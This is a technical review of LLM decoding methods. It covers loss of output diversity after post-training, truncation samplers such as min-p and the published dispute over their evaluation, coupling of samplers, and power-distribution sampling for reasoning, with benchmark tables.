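Post-training makes next-token distributions more peaked and can also make whole answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B on 200 questions about common misconceptions, with ten answers per question at temperature 1. Answers were grouped if they shared enough word pairs. The base model averaged 9.3 groups per question and the tuned model 3.6. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one.

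Both versions used compressed files in a format made for llama.cpp, which truncates by default, so truncation may have been on. It would have been on for both, and that alone would not explain why only one of them gave uniform answers.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how output diversity changes during training. They used Olmo 3, an open model family that publishes a version after each training stage, and sampled 16 answers per prompt from each version, all at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The table gives each version's average variety in meaning over 15 tasks, as a share of the base model's.

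| Training path | After example answers | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Direct-answer model | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

With the sampler held fixed, post-training removed about two-thirds of the variety in both of the usual post-training paths. This probably understates the loss, because the base model was sampled at temperature 0.6 instead of its recommended 1, which would have reduced its variety. Most of the reasoning model's loss came in the first stage, when it was trained on answers written by only two other models. Its answers became more alike in content but stayed varied in wording.

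Karouzos and colleagues attribute over 90% of the lost variety on a set of programming problems to the removal of wrong answers. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. For stories, the effective number of distinct outputs among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

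*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) points out a weakness in comparisons between base and post-trained models, including its own. The two differ in ability as well as in training, and a base model run without a chat format may ramble in ways that look like variety. Some of the 9.3 groups in the Qwen comparison may therefore be answers that wandered off the question. This objection applies less to the Olmo result, because reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the variety, while accuracy on grade-school maths stayed far below that of the fully trained models.

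### Does a looser sampler bring the variety back?

Truncation makes text from base models more alike and less like human writing. In the Llama 3.2 experiment, raising top-p from 0.3 to 0.95 increased the vocabulary score from 24 to 84, and removing truncation altogether increased it to 121.

Sampling settings affect post-trained models much less. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with min-p at 0.1 and a temperature of 2. If the temperature is applied first, as in Nguyen and colleagues' examples, these settings keep every token that was originally at least 1% as likely as the top one, and a token at that 1% threshold becomes 10% as likely. The share of similarities above 0.8 still fell only from 79% to 61%. The test changed both the cut-off and the temperature, so part of the fall comes from the temperature.

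Raising the temperature alone has not worked well either. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* reports that it failed to restore variety in a tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, though that experiment didn't test min-p. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) had base and tuned Qwen models write comments on news stories at different temperatures, and measured variety by grouping comments with the same meaning. The tuned models' comments varied much less than the base models', and high enough temperatures made the comments incoherent.

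The likely reason is that a post-trained model gives little probability to the words a cut-off would remove. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) tested models on science questions under different sampling settings. Base models' performance fell by up to 31% when the settings moved away from the defaults, while post-trained models' performance hardly changed. If a model already puts 97% of its probability on one word, top-p at 0.9 and at 0.95 both keep only that word, and removing the cut-off gives all other words a combined probability of just 3%.

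Changing the probabilities themselves has a clearer effect. *Mind the Gap* (2025) mixes the base model's probabilities into the tuned model's at each step, but only for the tokens that survive truncation. This made the output of every model tested more varied, except that of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned models' probabilities had therefore been suppressing variety that truncation still allowed. Mixing before truncation added more variety but often produced poor text.

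To the extent that truncation makes texts more alike, it does so by deleting tokens, and uneven rescaling probably adds little. Under top-k, rescaling favours texts that pass through open-ended contexts, which works against the stock phrases to which a model gives the highest probability. In Gareev and colleagues' comparison, texts from q* were more alike than texts from q at the same k in most settings.

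None of these studies sampled the same base and post-trained models with and without truncation, so none directly measured the effects of truncation and post-training or how they interact. The indirect evidence suggests that post-training is the main reason assistants' answers are similar. Post-training removed about two-thirds of Olmo's variety while the sampler stayed the same, whereas an aggressive change of sampler left most of the similarity between assistants' answers. Truncation probably accounts for the missing rare answers and a modest part of the average similarity. It can account for much more of the similarity in base models and at tight settings such as k = 10.

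## Do min-p and newer cut-off rules avoid the problem?

Min-p and later cut-off rules change which tokens a sampler deletes, but they still rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens at every step. They can reduce the local normalisation distortion only if the new cut-off happens to remove a more consistent share of probability from step to step.

### What min-p was meant to fix

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p for writing at high temperatures, where top-p keeps many unlikely tokens. In the earlier example, there is one obvious token and 50,000 others, each a ten-millionth as likely. At temperature 1.5, the obvious token's probability is only 0.48. Top-p at 0.9 keeps about 40,000 of the others and draws one of them nearly half the time. Min-p at 0.1 keeps only the obvious token, because each of the others is only 0.002% as likely.

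Min-p's protection also weakens as the temperature rises. A temperature T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so min-p with fraction m keeps a token a when

p(a | h) / p(top token | h) ≥ m^T

With m = 0.1, min-p keeps a token if its original probability is at least a tenth of the top token's at temperature 1, a thousandth at temperature 3 and a ten-billionth at temperature 10. In the example, min-p keeps all 50,000 unlikely tokens once the temperature reaches 7.

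### The same formula applies

Like top-k and top-p, min-p rescales the surviving tokens' probabilities at every step without accounting for what each token leads to. The distortion formula, C divided by the product of Z along the text, therefore applies to min-p too. If the temperature comes first, p is the distribution after the temperature adjustment.

In the same four-symbol language, min-p at 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.16 at the first step, so both a (0.8) and b (0.2) pass. After a, the threshold is 0.18, which removes b (0.1) and leaves Z = 0.9. After b, all four symbols tie, so min-p keeps them all and Z = 1. The surviving texts have a total probability of C = 0.92.

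| Text | Model, p | Product of Z | Step by step, q | Rescaled once, q* | Distortion, q/q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.783 | 1.02 |
| ab | 0.08 | deleted | 0 | 0 | – |
| ba, bb, bc, bd (each) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.92 |

Step-by-step rescaling inflates the probability of texts that begin with b under top-k but deflates it under min-p, because min-p deletes nothing where the candidates are equally likely.

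Min-p deletes the most probability when one token is much more likely than each of a long tail of others. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three and deletes 10% of the probability, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first and deletes 20%. Each such min-p step multiplies a text's probability by 1.25, so a text with ten more of these steps than another gains a factor of about 9 over it. If the top token had 30%, two others had 10% each, and the remaining 50% were spread over tokens below 3% each, min-p would delete that 50%, and ten such steps would give a factor of about 1,000.

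The size of the distortion on real models is less clear. Kempton and Burrell measured it for top-k, top-p and temperature but not for min-p. Khanbayov and Kurban logged min-p's retained mass on real models, but they compared min-p with other cut-off rules, not with q* on min-p's own allowed sets. People also tend to use min-p with a temperature above 1, which rescales at each step and adds its own distortion.

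### The case for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks on Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. They used the GSM8K maths problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05 or 0.1.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
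| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

Min-p clearly degrades more slowly as the temperature rises. The GPQA scores are less impressive than they look, though, because guessing would score 25% and, with 448 questions, a score near 27% has a standard error of about 2 points. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than any score in the table.

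The effect is clearer in a stronger model. Llama 3.1 70B solved 61.0% of GSM8K at temperature 3 with min-p at 0.2, and 0.08% with top-p at 0.9. At temperature 0.7, the scores were 92.4% with min-p and 93.5% with top-p.

In a creative-writing test, a small open chat model answered prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from pure sampling. Min-p at 0.1 with temperature 1.5 won 56.5% of the comparisons, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. That was the highest win rate among several dozen settings, and the same setting won only 52.9% with a different random seed.

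In the first human study, 70 people, 54 of whom passed the attention checks, rated stories by Llama 3 70B. They scored sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity, at three temperatures and with a tight and a loose cut-off. With the loose settings (min-p 0.05, top-p 0.9), min-p scored 8.02 for quality and top-p scored 7.67 at temperature 1. At temperature 3, the scores were 7.57 and 7.11. Min-p's lead was much larger with the tight settings, but there top-p was set to 0.1. It therefore kept a single token wherever the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.1, which made it behave almost like greedy decoding.

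Every participant also read the same three stories for each setting, so adding raters gives a better estimate of what people think of those stories but little information about what else the sampler would have written.

### The re-analysis

*Turning Up the Heat* received one of the highest review scores at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then examined its evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that none of it supports the claim that min-p is better.

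They found that the human study had also collected ratings for pure sampling, which made up a third of all the scores, and that the original paper omitted them without disclosure. Nguyen and colleagues later added them to the table. At temperature 1 with the loose settings, pure sampling scored 7.96 for quality, almost the same as min-p's 8.02.

The original analysis had pooled all the settings, including the one with top-p at 0.1, in a single significance test. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the loose settings separately, comparing min-p with top-p and with pure sampling on both ratings at each of the three temperatures. Five of the 12 comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% level. Twelve independent tests at that level would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time, so they applied a standard correction that makes each test stricter. After the correction, only min-p's advantage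 over pure sampling on quality at temperature 3 remained significant.

They also reread the participants' written comments and counted more people who preferred pure sampling than min-p. In the creative-writing comparison, they found that min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as pure sampling. The min-p paper originally reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p, though its latest version gives the higher top-p score. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, which came from a search with many false matches.

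Extra tuning matters because luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. If ten settings are equally good and each score has a random error of one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 20 settings, it will look about 1.9 points better.

To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They tested pure sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings for each cut-off rule and three random seeds. They drew the same number of settings for each rule, recorded each rule's best score, and repeated this 150 times for every number from 1 to 100. With equal tuning, min-p scored about as well as the other rules. This sweep and a repeat of it took about 6,000 GPU-hours.

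The repeat addressed Nguyen and colleagues' objection that the prompts followed a format meant only for Llama models. With the standard format, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models, and the other results barely changed.

Taking the best score over all temperatures favours low ones, where the cut-off hardly matters. So the sweep shows that min-p does not raise the best accuracy a model can reach, but it does not test how min-p performs when the temperature is already set to 2. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing rules at a fixed temperature by arguing that people commonly choose one and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, but point out that every sampler performs worse at those temperatures than at ordinary ones.

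Higher temperatures might still be worth using if they provide variety that lower temperatures can't. Nguyen and colleagues compared min-p and top-p on GSM8K, using 20 settings for each. They took a majority vote over several answers and measured how varied the correct ones were. Min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and variety. The test used only one model, Mistral 7B, and measured variety indirectly, from the spread of the answers' numerical representations. The larger sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't contradict this result.

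### The second human study

Nguyen and colleagues responded to the criticism with a new study. They replaced the three short stories per setting with one full-length story, recruited people experienced in judging AI output, gave them 45 minutes instead of 30, and told them to penalise incoherence. The table gives the average quality ratings.

| Temperature | Pure sampling | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.1 | Top-p, 0.95 | Min-p, 0.05 |
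|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.43 / 7.20 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 1.03 / 1.30 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.03 / 1.00 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

(Participants rated pure sampling twice, once alongside each pair of settings.)

Min-p's stories stayed readable at settings where top-p's did not. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out, as their main point about the new data, that min-p's best scores at temperatures 2 and 3 were no higher than its best at temperature 1. They also say that one of min-p's diversity scores, reported as 7.80, should be 5.80 according to the published ratings. A score of 7.80 would be the highest for diversity in the study. Without it, the highest is min-p's 7.10 at temperature 2, against 6.97 at temperature 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

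The software also changed between the studies. Nguyen and colleagues had discovered that the Transformers library, which they used for the first study, applies temperature after truncation, as llama.cpp does. In that order, temperature doesn't affect which tokens are allowed. They switched to vLLM, which applies temperature first, the order they consider correct.

The first study can therefore be read as a test of a different remedy, which is to apply temperature last. At temperature 3, top-p at 0.9 scored 7.11 for quality with temperature applied last and 1.23 with it applied first. Stricter raters in the second study explain some of the drop, but much of the problem that min-p addresses may come from applying temperature before truncation.

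The order of temperature and cut-off can't explain why pure sampling's score at temperature 3 fell from 6.83 to 1.00, because pure sampling has no cut-off. The most likely explanation, apart from stricter raters, is that Transformers' default top-k of 50 was on during the first study. If so, the scores labelled as pure sampling came from a truncated sampler.

### The rules that followed

Each of the other rules has its own way of deciding where to cut.

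- Epsilon-sampling cuts at a fixed probability and eta-sampling at a nearly fixed one.
- Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by how close their surprise, −ln p, is to the average surprise at that step (the entropy), and keeps the closest until they reach a set total. It can delete the likeliest token. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a target of 0.6, it keeps the two tokens at 0.3.
- Top-n-sigma works on the model's raw scores. It keeps tokens whose score lies within n standard deviations of the top score, where the standard deviation covers the whole vocabulary.
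- Min-k, which Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Min-k Sampling*, sorts the raw scores, divides each drop between neighbours by its position in the list, and cuts at the largest result. With scores of 10, 9.5, 6 and 5.8, the results are 0.5, 1.75 and 0.07, so it keeps two tokens. When the scores are nearly flat, a second formula sets a minimum number of tokens.
- Top-H keeps as much probability as it can without letting the entropy of the kept tokens exceed a limit.
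- Top-W also considers meaning. Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models*, use the model's own numerical representations of tokens to measure how far the deleted tokens lie from the kept ones. The rule looks for a set that is close to what it deletes, has low entropy and retains a lot of probability.

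Top-n-sigma and min-k keep the same tokens at every temperature. Dividing all the scores by T scales the gaps, the range and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the comparisons that set the cut-off don't change. Ding and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that Llama 3 8B solved.

| Rule | Temperature 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
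| Top-k, 20 | 75.4 | 54.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 76.3 | 46.6 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 75.4 | 62.7 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Top-n-sigma, 1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Min-k | 77.4 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 74.8 |

Min-p's decline follows from the inequality above. At temperature 5 and m = 0.1, it keeps any token that was originally at least a hundred-thousandth as likely as the top one. Top-k also collapses, even though temperature doesn't change which tokens it keeps. A high temperature makes the wrong tokens it keeps at peaked steps almost as likely as the right one.

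The temperature at which accuracy collapses also depends on the model. Qwen3 4B still solved 91.7% of the problems at temperature 3 with either top-p or min-p.

Ding and colleagues had an AI judge compare each rule's creative writing with that from greedy decoding. At temperature 3, min-p won 51.6% of comparisons on Llama 3 8B and 46.6% on Qwen3 4B, while top-p won almost none. At temperature 1, min-p did better than top-p on Llama and worse on Qwen. This independent test supports Nguyen and colleagues' findings at high temperatures and Schaeffer and colleagues' findings at ordinary ones. When four people compared 200 pairs of texts from min-k and top-n-sigma, they preferred min-k 75 times and top-n-sigma 67 times, with 58 ties. The difference was not significant.

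All of these rules still rescale at each step. Top-W comes closest to accounting for the resulting distortion. Its objective includes a penalty proportional to ln(1/Z), where Z is the probability kept at that step, and the sum of ln(1/Z) along a text is the logarithm of the text's distortion, up to a constant. The penalty discourages deleting a lot of probability at any one step, but it doesn't make the deletions equal across steps or account for the text that can follow a surviving token. Gholami Davoodi and colleagues report that Top-W scored highest on GSM8K in 13 of 15 combinations of model and temperature, but they did not compare it with a version rescaled once over whole texts.

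### Why any two of these rules are nested

Except for locally typical sampling and Top-W, every rule above sorts the tokens by probability and keeps only those at the top of the list. When two of these rules cut the same list, the smaller set of kept tokens therefore always lies inside the larger one. Khanbayov and Kurban call such rules nested, and found no exceptions in nearly a billion logged cut-offs.

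Because the slices are nested, we can easily calculate how far apart two rules are at a given step. Suppose rule A keeps the shorter slice, with retained mass Z_A, and rule B keeps the longer one, with retained mass Z_B. A token drawn from B falls inside A's slice with probability Z_A / Z_B, and in that case both samplers write it. Otherwise, B writes that token and A draws again from its own slice.

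This procedure gives each sampler its correct distribution. For B it does so by construction. For a token with probability p in A's slice, the chance that A writes it is

p / Z_B + (1 − Z_A / Z_B) × p / Z_A = p / Z_A

which is what A should give it. The samplers write different tokens with probability 1 − Z_A / Z_B, and no other way of pairing their draws can make them differ less often. This probability is therefore the total variation distance between the two rules at that step:

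distance = 1 − Z_A / Z_B

In the first section's example, top-k with k = 3 kept 0.98 of the probability at the peaked step and top-p at 0.9 kept 0.92, and the distance between the two truncated distributions was 0.06. At the flat step, top-k kept 0.03 and top-p kept 0.90, and the distance was 0.97.

Statisticians call this step-by-step pairing of two samplers a coupling. The two texts stay identical until a draw first lands between the two cut-offs. On one GSM8K problem, min-p and top-p produced the same first eight tokens and differed at the ninth. Both reached the right answer.

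Small differences at each step add up quickly. If Z_A / Z_B were 0.997 at every step, two texts would have only about a 5% chance of still being identical after 1,024 tokens. This is why about 94% of pairs diverged within 1,024 tokens in Khanbayov and Kurban's test of min-p at 0.05 against top-p at 0.95. The rate predicted from the retained masses alone was 94.5%.

Retained masses also give an upper limit on how much the two rules' distortions differ. Khanbayov and Kurban tuned min-p and top-p to retain about 95% of the probability on average, then ran Qwen3 8B on competition maths problems. The absolute differences between the logarithms of the two retained masses, summed over up to 1,024 tokens, averaged 13.7 nats, or about 0.013 per token. The gap between the two rules' log distortions, leaving out C, averages no more than that. So on maths, min-p and top-p rescale by similar amounts at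 a typical step. The limit is too loose to show much about whole texts, since 13.7 nats is a factor of about 860,000.

### What this means for choosing a cut-off

Two coupled samplers can score differently on a question only if their texts diverge. So the accuracy gap can't exceed the share of texts that diverge, but this bound is useful only when that share is small. The table shows this share and the measured gap for six pairs of settings on Qwen3 1.7B, with 200 problems, five samples per problem and a limit of 256 tokens. A positive gap means the first rule did better.

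| Pair of settings | Texts that part | Accuracy gap, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.05, top-p 0.95 | 71% | 1.7 | 0.0 to 3.4 |
| Top-k 10, top-p 0.7 | 99% | −2.3 | −5.2 to 0.6 |
| Min-p 0.01, min-p 0.3 | 99% | 1.3 | −1.5 to 4.1 |
| Top-k 10, top-k 320 | 54% | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| Top-p 0.98, top-p 0.99 | 44% | −0.2 | −1.4 to 1.0 |
| Top-k 80, top-k 320 | 17% | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

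Every interval includes zero. Most of the gaps are small because many different wordings lead to the same answer. The model also kept writing after it had answered, so some texts differed only in what followed the answer.

The coupling reduces the data needed for such comparisons, because pairs of texts that never diverge contribute a difference of exactly zero instead of random noise. For min-p against top-p, it cut the variance to about a quarter of what it was when the samplers answered the same questions without coupling. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a one-point difference between these two would still take about 6,300 questions with one sample each. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and AIME 2025 has 30, so each AIME question would need about 210 samples.

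For short-answer tasks at a temperature of 1 or below, there is little reason to prefer one of these rules over another. At higher temperatures the choice matters, and rules work best if their allowed set adapts to the model's certainty but does not depend on temperature. The allowed sets of top-p and min-p also don't depend on temperature if the software applies the temperature last.

Unlike maths problems, open-ended writing has no answer key by which differently worded texts can count as the same answer. If min-p makes a story's opening line more likely than top-p does, the whole story changes with it, and maths benchmarks don't measure whether readers would prefer the new story.

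## Can one sample from a distribution over whole texts instead?

Sampling from a distribution over whole texts is possible in principle, and it is easy for short texts. For long texts, it is impractical to compute survival probabilities (the chance that a continuation contains no deleted token) or to restart whenever the sampler draws a deleted token. If a rule keeps 90% of the probability at every step, a 500-token text takes about 10²³ restarts on average.

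Practical samplers therefore approximate the whole-text distribution. Gareev and colleagues approximated q*, the whole-text counterpart of top-k. Most later work instead approximates the power distribution, because it seems to make models better at maths and code without further training. The power distribution raises each whole text's probability to a power, α, and is the whole-text counterpart of a low temperature.

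An exact sample from the power distribution is even harder to get. One could draw a text y from the model and keep it with probability p(y)^(α−1), so that the kept texts follow the power distribution exactly. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) reports that plain samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model have an average log-probability of −0.32 per token on competition maths problems. With α = 4, this procedure would keep a typical 600-token solution about once in 10²⁴⁷ attempts.

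### What a low temperature gets wrong

Lowering the temperature at each token does not generally give the power distribution. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls the belief that it does a common misconception and gives a small counterexample. In a version of that example, a model can write only three texts, with the probabilities below, and the power is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

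| Text | Model | Power distribution | Temperature 0.5 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| ba | 0.275 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The most likely text is *ab*, but the more likely first token is *b*, because two texts begin with it. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and renormalizing makes the sampler start with *a* 57% of the time. Squaring the first-token probabilities instead, 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*, makes it start with *a* only 40% of the time, less often than the unaltered model.

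Higher powers widen the gap. In the first section's example of greedy decoding, A had probability 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, while B had probability 0.4 and one ending with probability 0.9. At a power of 4, texts sampled from the power distribution start with B 99% of the time, while step-by-step sampling at temperature 0.25 starts with A 84% of the time.

The reason is the same as for truncation. Under the power distribution, the next token a after the text h has a probability proportional to

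p(a | h)^α × z(ha)

where z(ha) is the sum of p(c | ha)^α over all continuations c. A per-token temperature uses p(a | h)^α and leaves out z, just as top-k leaves out the survival probability.

Tomihari and Sato express the gap in terms of the Rényi entropy of the continuations. This is a measure of spread, and for n equally likely continuations it equals ln n. They prove that, for any two tokens a and b,

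(odds of a against b under the power distribution) / (odds under per-token temperature) = exp((1 − α) × (H(a) − H(b)))

where H(a) and H(b) are the Rényi entropies, of order α, of what follows each token. In the three-text example, H(a) is 0 and H(b) is ln 2, so the ratio is 2. With a power of 4, a token followed by one certain continuation gains a factor of 1,000 over a token followed by ten equally likely ones.

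Karan and Du think this is why the power distribution suits reasoning. Whether the final answer is right often depends on a few pivotal tokens, such as those that choose the method. A wrong choice can have a high probability because many mediocre continuations follow it and their probabilities add up. The power distribution gives such a token less weight, since each of those continuations is unlikely on its own.

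### Redrawing the end of a draft

Karan and Du's sampler writes a draft and then revises it, using the Metropolis–Hastings method. It picks a random position, keeps everything before it, and writes a new ending at temperature 1/α. It then decides whether to switch to the new ending. Let Zα(h) be the sum of p(b | h)^α over all tokens b, which is the number a temperature divides by at each step. For endings of equal length, the probability of switching simplifies to

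the smaller of 1 and (product of Zα along the new ending) / (product of Zα along the old ending)

This is the rule Gareev and colleagues used for q*, with Zα in place of Z. Zα is near 1 where the model is certain and small where many tokens are plausible, so the sampler gradually moves towards texts that the model writes with confidence. In the three-text example, Zα is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. The sampler therefore always accepts a proposed switch from a draft that starts with b to one that starts with a, but accepts the reverse only half the time. In the long run, 57% of drafts start with a, which is the correct share.

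A sampler that started from a complete draft would need a huge number of revisions for a long text, so Karan and Du grow the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block they make ten revisions, any of which can reach back to the beginning of the text. For their average solution of 679 tokens, the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiplier rises to 40 for a text at their limit of 3,072 tokens.

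They tested a power of 4 on 500 competition maths problems (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 science questions from GPQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of their three models. The last row for each model shows the same model after reinforcement learning on maths problems.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, pure sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
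| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, pure sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning on maths and beats it on programming. But sampling each token at a temperature of 0.25 already provides most of the gain. On MATH500, this accounts for 19 of the Qwen model's 25 points, and sharpening whole texts instead of single tokens adds the other 6. With the Phi model, power sampling leads reinforcement learning by 60 points on programming, largely because the training made that model worse at programming.

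Karan and Du also ran AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to general requests with GPT-4 Turbo's. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B had a win rate of 7.1% with pure sampling. Sharpening each token's distribution with a low temperature reduced it to 5.3%, while sharpening the distribution over whole texts with power sampling raised it to 8.6%. For Phi, the low temperature did slightly better than power sampling.

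Cutting at random positions is inefficient if only a few tokens are pivotal. If a proof commits to its strategy at the tenth of 600 tokens, only one random cut in 60 is early enough to change it. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper is also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, cut more often where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just risen. To test whether these places are real decision points, they wrote a solution to each MATH500 problem and drew 16 new endings from each of several cuts. Distinct final answers made up 63% of the new endings when the cut fell at one of the largest rises in entropy, and 47% when it fell at one of the smallest. They also prove that, in an idealised tree of solutions, the number of revisions their method needs grows with the number of decisions, while with random cuts it can grow with the length of the text.

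*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal to save time. Its sampler revises a block only if some token in it is uncertain, and 57% of the blocks in the programming answers had no such token. It ran up to 12.6 times faster than Karan and Du's method. In exchange, it leaves a correction out of the switching rule, so its target is no longer exactly the power distribution.

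Karan and Du's program has a flaw of this kind. It stops each rewrite at the current draft's length, so a revision can shorten a text but never lengthen it. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of revisions recovers the right distribution. In its example, a text has at most two tokens, counting the end marker, and the model chooses between a and the end marker with equal probability. With a power of 2, one third of all texts should have two tokens. A sampler with this flaw eventually produces none, and half its output is the single token a, cut off before the end marker.

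Letting every rewrite run to a fixed maximum length removes the flaw. Theodoropoulos and colleagues also run several drafts at different powers and let neighbouring drafts swap. Drafts at low powers explore more freely. If the lower-power draft has the likelier text, the two always swap. Otherwise they swap with a probability that depends on the gap in likelihood. Deciding whether to swap requires only the texts' log-probabilities, which the sampler has already computed.

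### Growing many drafts at once

Revisions have to run one after another, which makes Metropolis–Hastings slow even on a powerful chip. Sequential Monte Carlo runs many drafts side by side instead. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use 64. Each draft carries a weight, and every new token multiplies the weight by

p(token | h)^α / (probability with which the sampler drew the token)

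If the sampler draws at temperature 1/α, this factor equals Zα(h) whichever token is drawn. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other way of drawing tokens without looking ahead has this property. A finished draft's weight is then the product of Zα along its text, the same quantity that determines whether Metropolis–Hastings switches drafts. In the three-text example, drafts that start with b have half the weight of those that start with a, which raises the share starting with a from 40% under temperature sampling to the correct 57%.

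Over hundreds of tokens, a few drafts come to hold nearly all the weight. The sampler checks the weights every 64 tokens and, if they are too uneven, copies the heavy drafts, drops most of the light ones and resets the weights. At the end it picks one draft at random in proportion to its weight. Without the copying step, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 76.2% to 72.6%. Azizi and colleagues also raise the power gradually over the first 100 tokens, because using the full power from the start favours drafts that happen to open predictably. Omitting this gradual increase lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

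On MATH500, the sampler took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis–Hastings took 16 to 28 times as long. Across all four benchmarks, the sampler was usually at least as accurate as Metropolis–Hastings. It still generates 64 drafts, but the time stays low because one chip processes them together. This suits someone running a model alone, but a company that fills its chips with many users' requests would pay for most of the drafts.

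The copying step also discards good drafts, because a draft's weight reflects how predictable its text has been so far, which is a poor guide to whether the answer will be right. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tests a gentler rule that limits how uneven the weights can get without making them equal. With this rule, the final set of drafts contained a correct answer more often in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy improved little when the sampler picked the final draft by weight, because the weights did not favour the correct drafts. Taking a majority vote over the distinct drafts did at least as well as picking by weight in 28 of 30 comparisons.

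### Estimating what comes next

The weights in sequential Monte Carlo depend only on the text so far, so they don't include the missing factor z, which depends on how the text could continue. Since z(h) is the average of p(c | h)^(α−1) over continuations c sampled from the model after h, a sampler can estimate it by generating a few continuations, called rollouts, and averaging that quantity over them.

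An early version, scalable power sampling, does this for the leading candidates at chosen points in a text, and takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) combines rollouts with parallel drafts. The method generates two short rollouts per draft, and only just before the sampler chooses which drafts to copy. The researchers also trained a small network to predict the result of the rollouts from the model's internal state, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math 7B with up to 32 drafts.

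| How the sampler chooses drafts | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 74.4 | 62.2 | 32.3 |
| Weights and rollouts | 78.2 | 61.6 | 42.9 |
| Weights and the trained network | 76.4 | 64.0 | 38.9 |

These are single runs, and a score on 198 science questions has a standard error of more than 3 points. With another model, DeepSeek-Math 7B, sampling at a plain low temperature scored 43.0% on GPQA, and all three versions scored about 33%.

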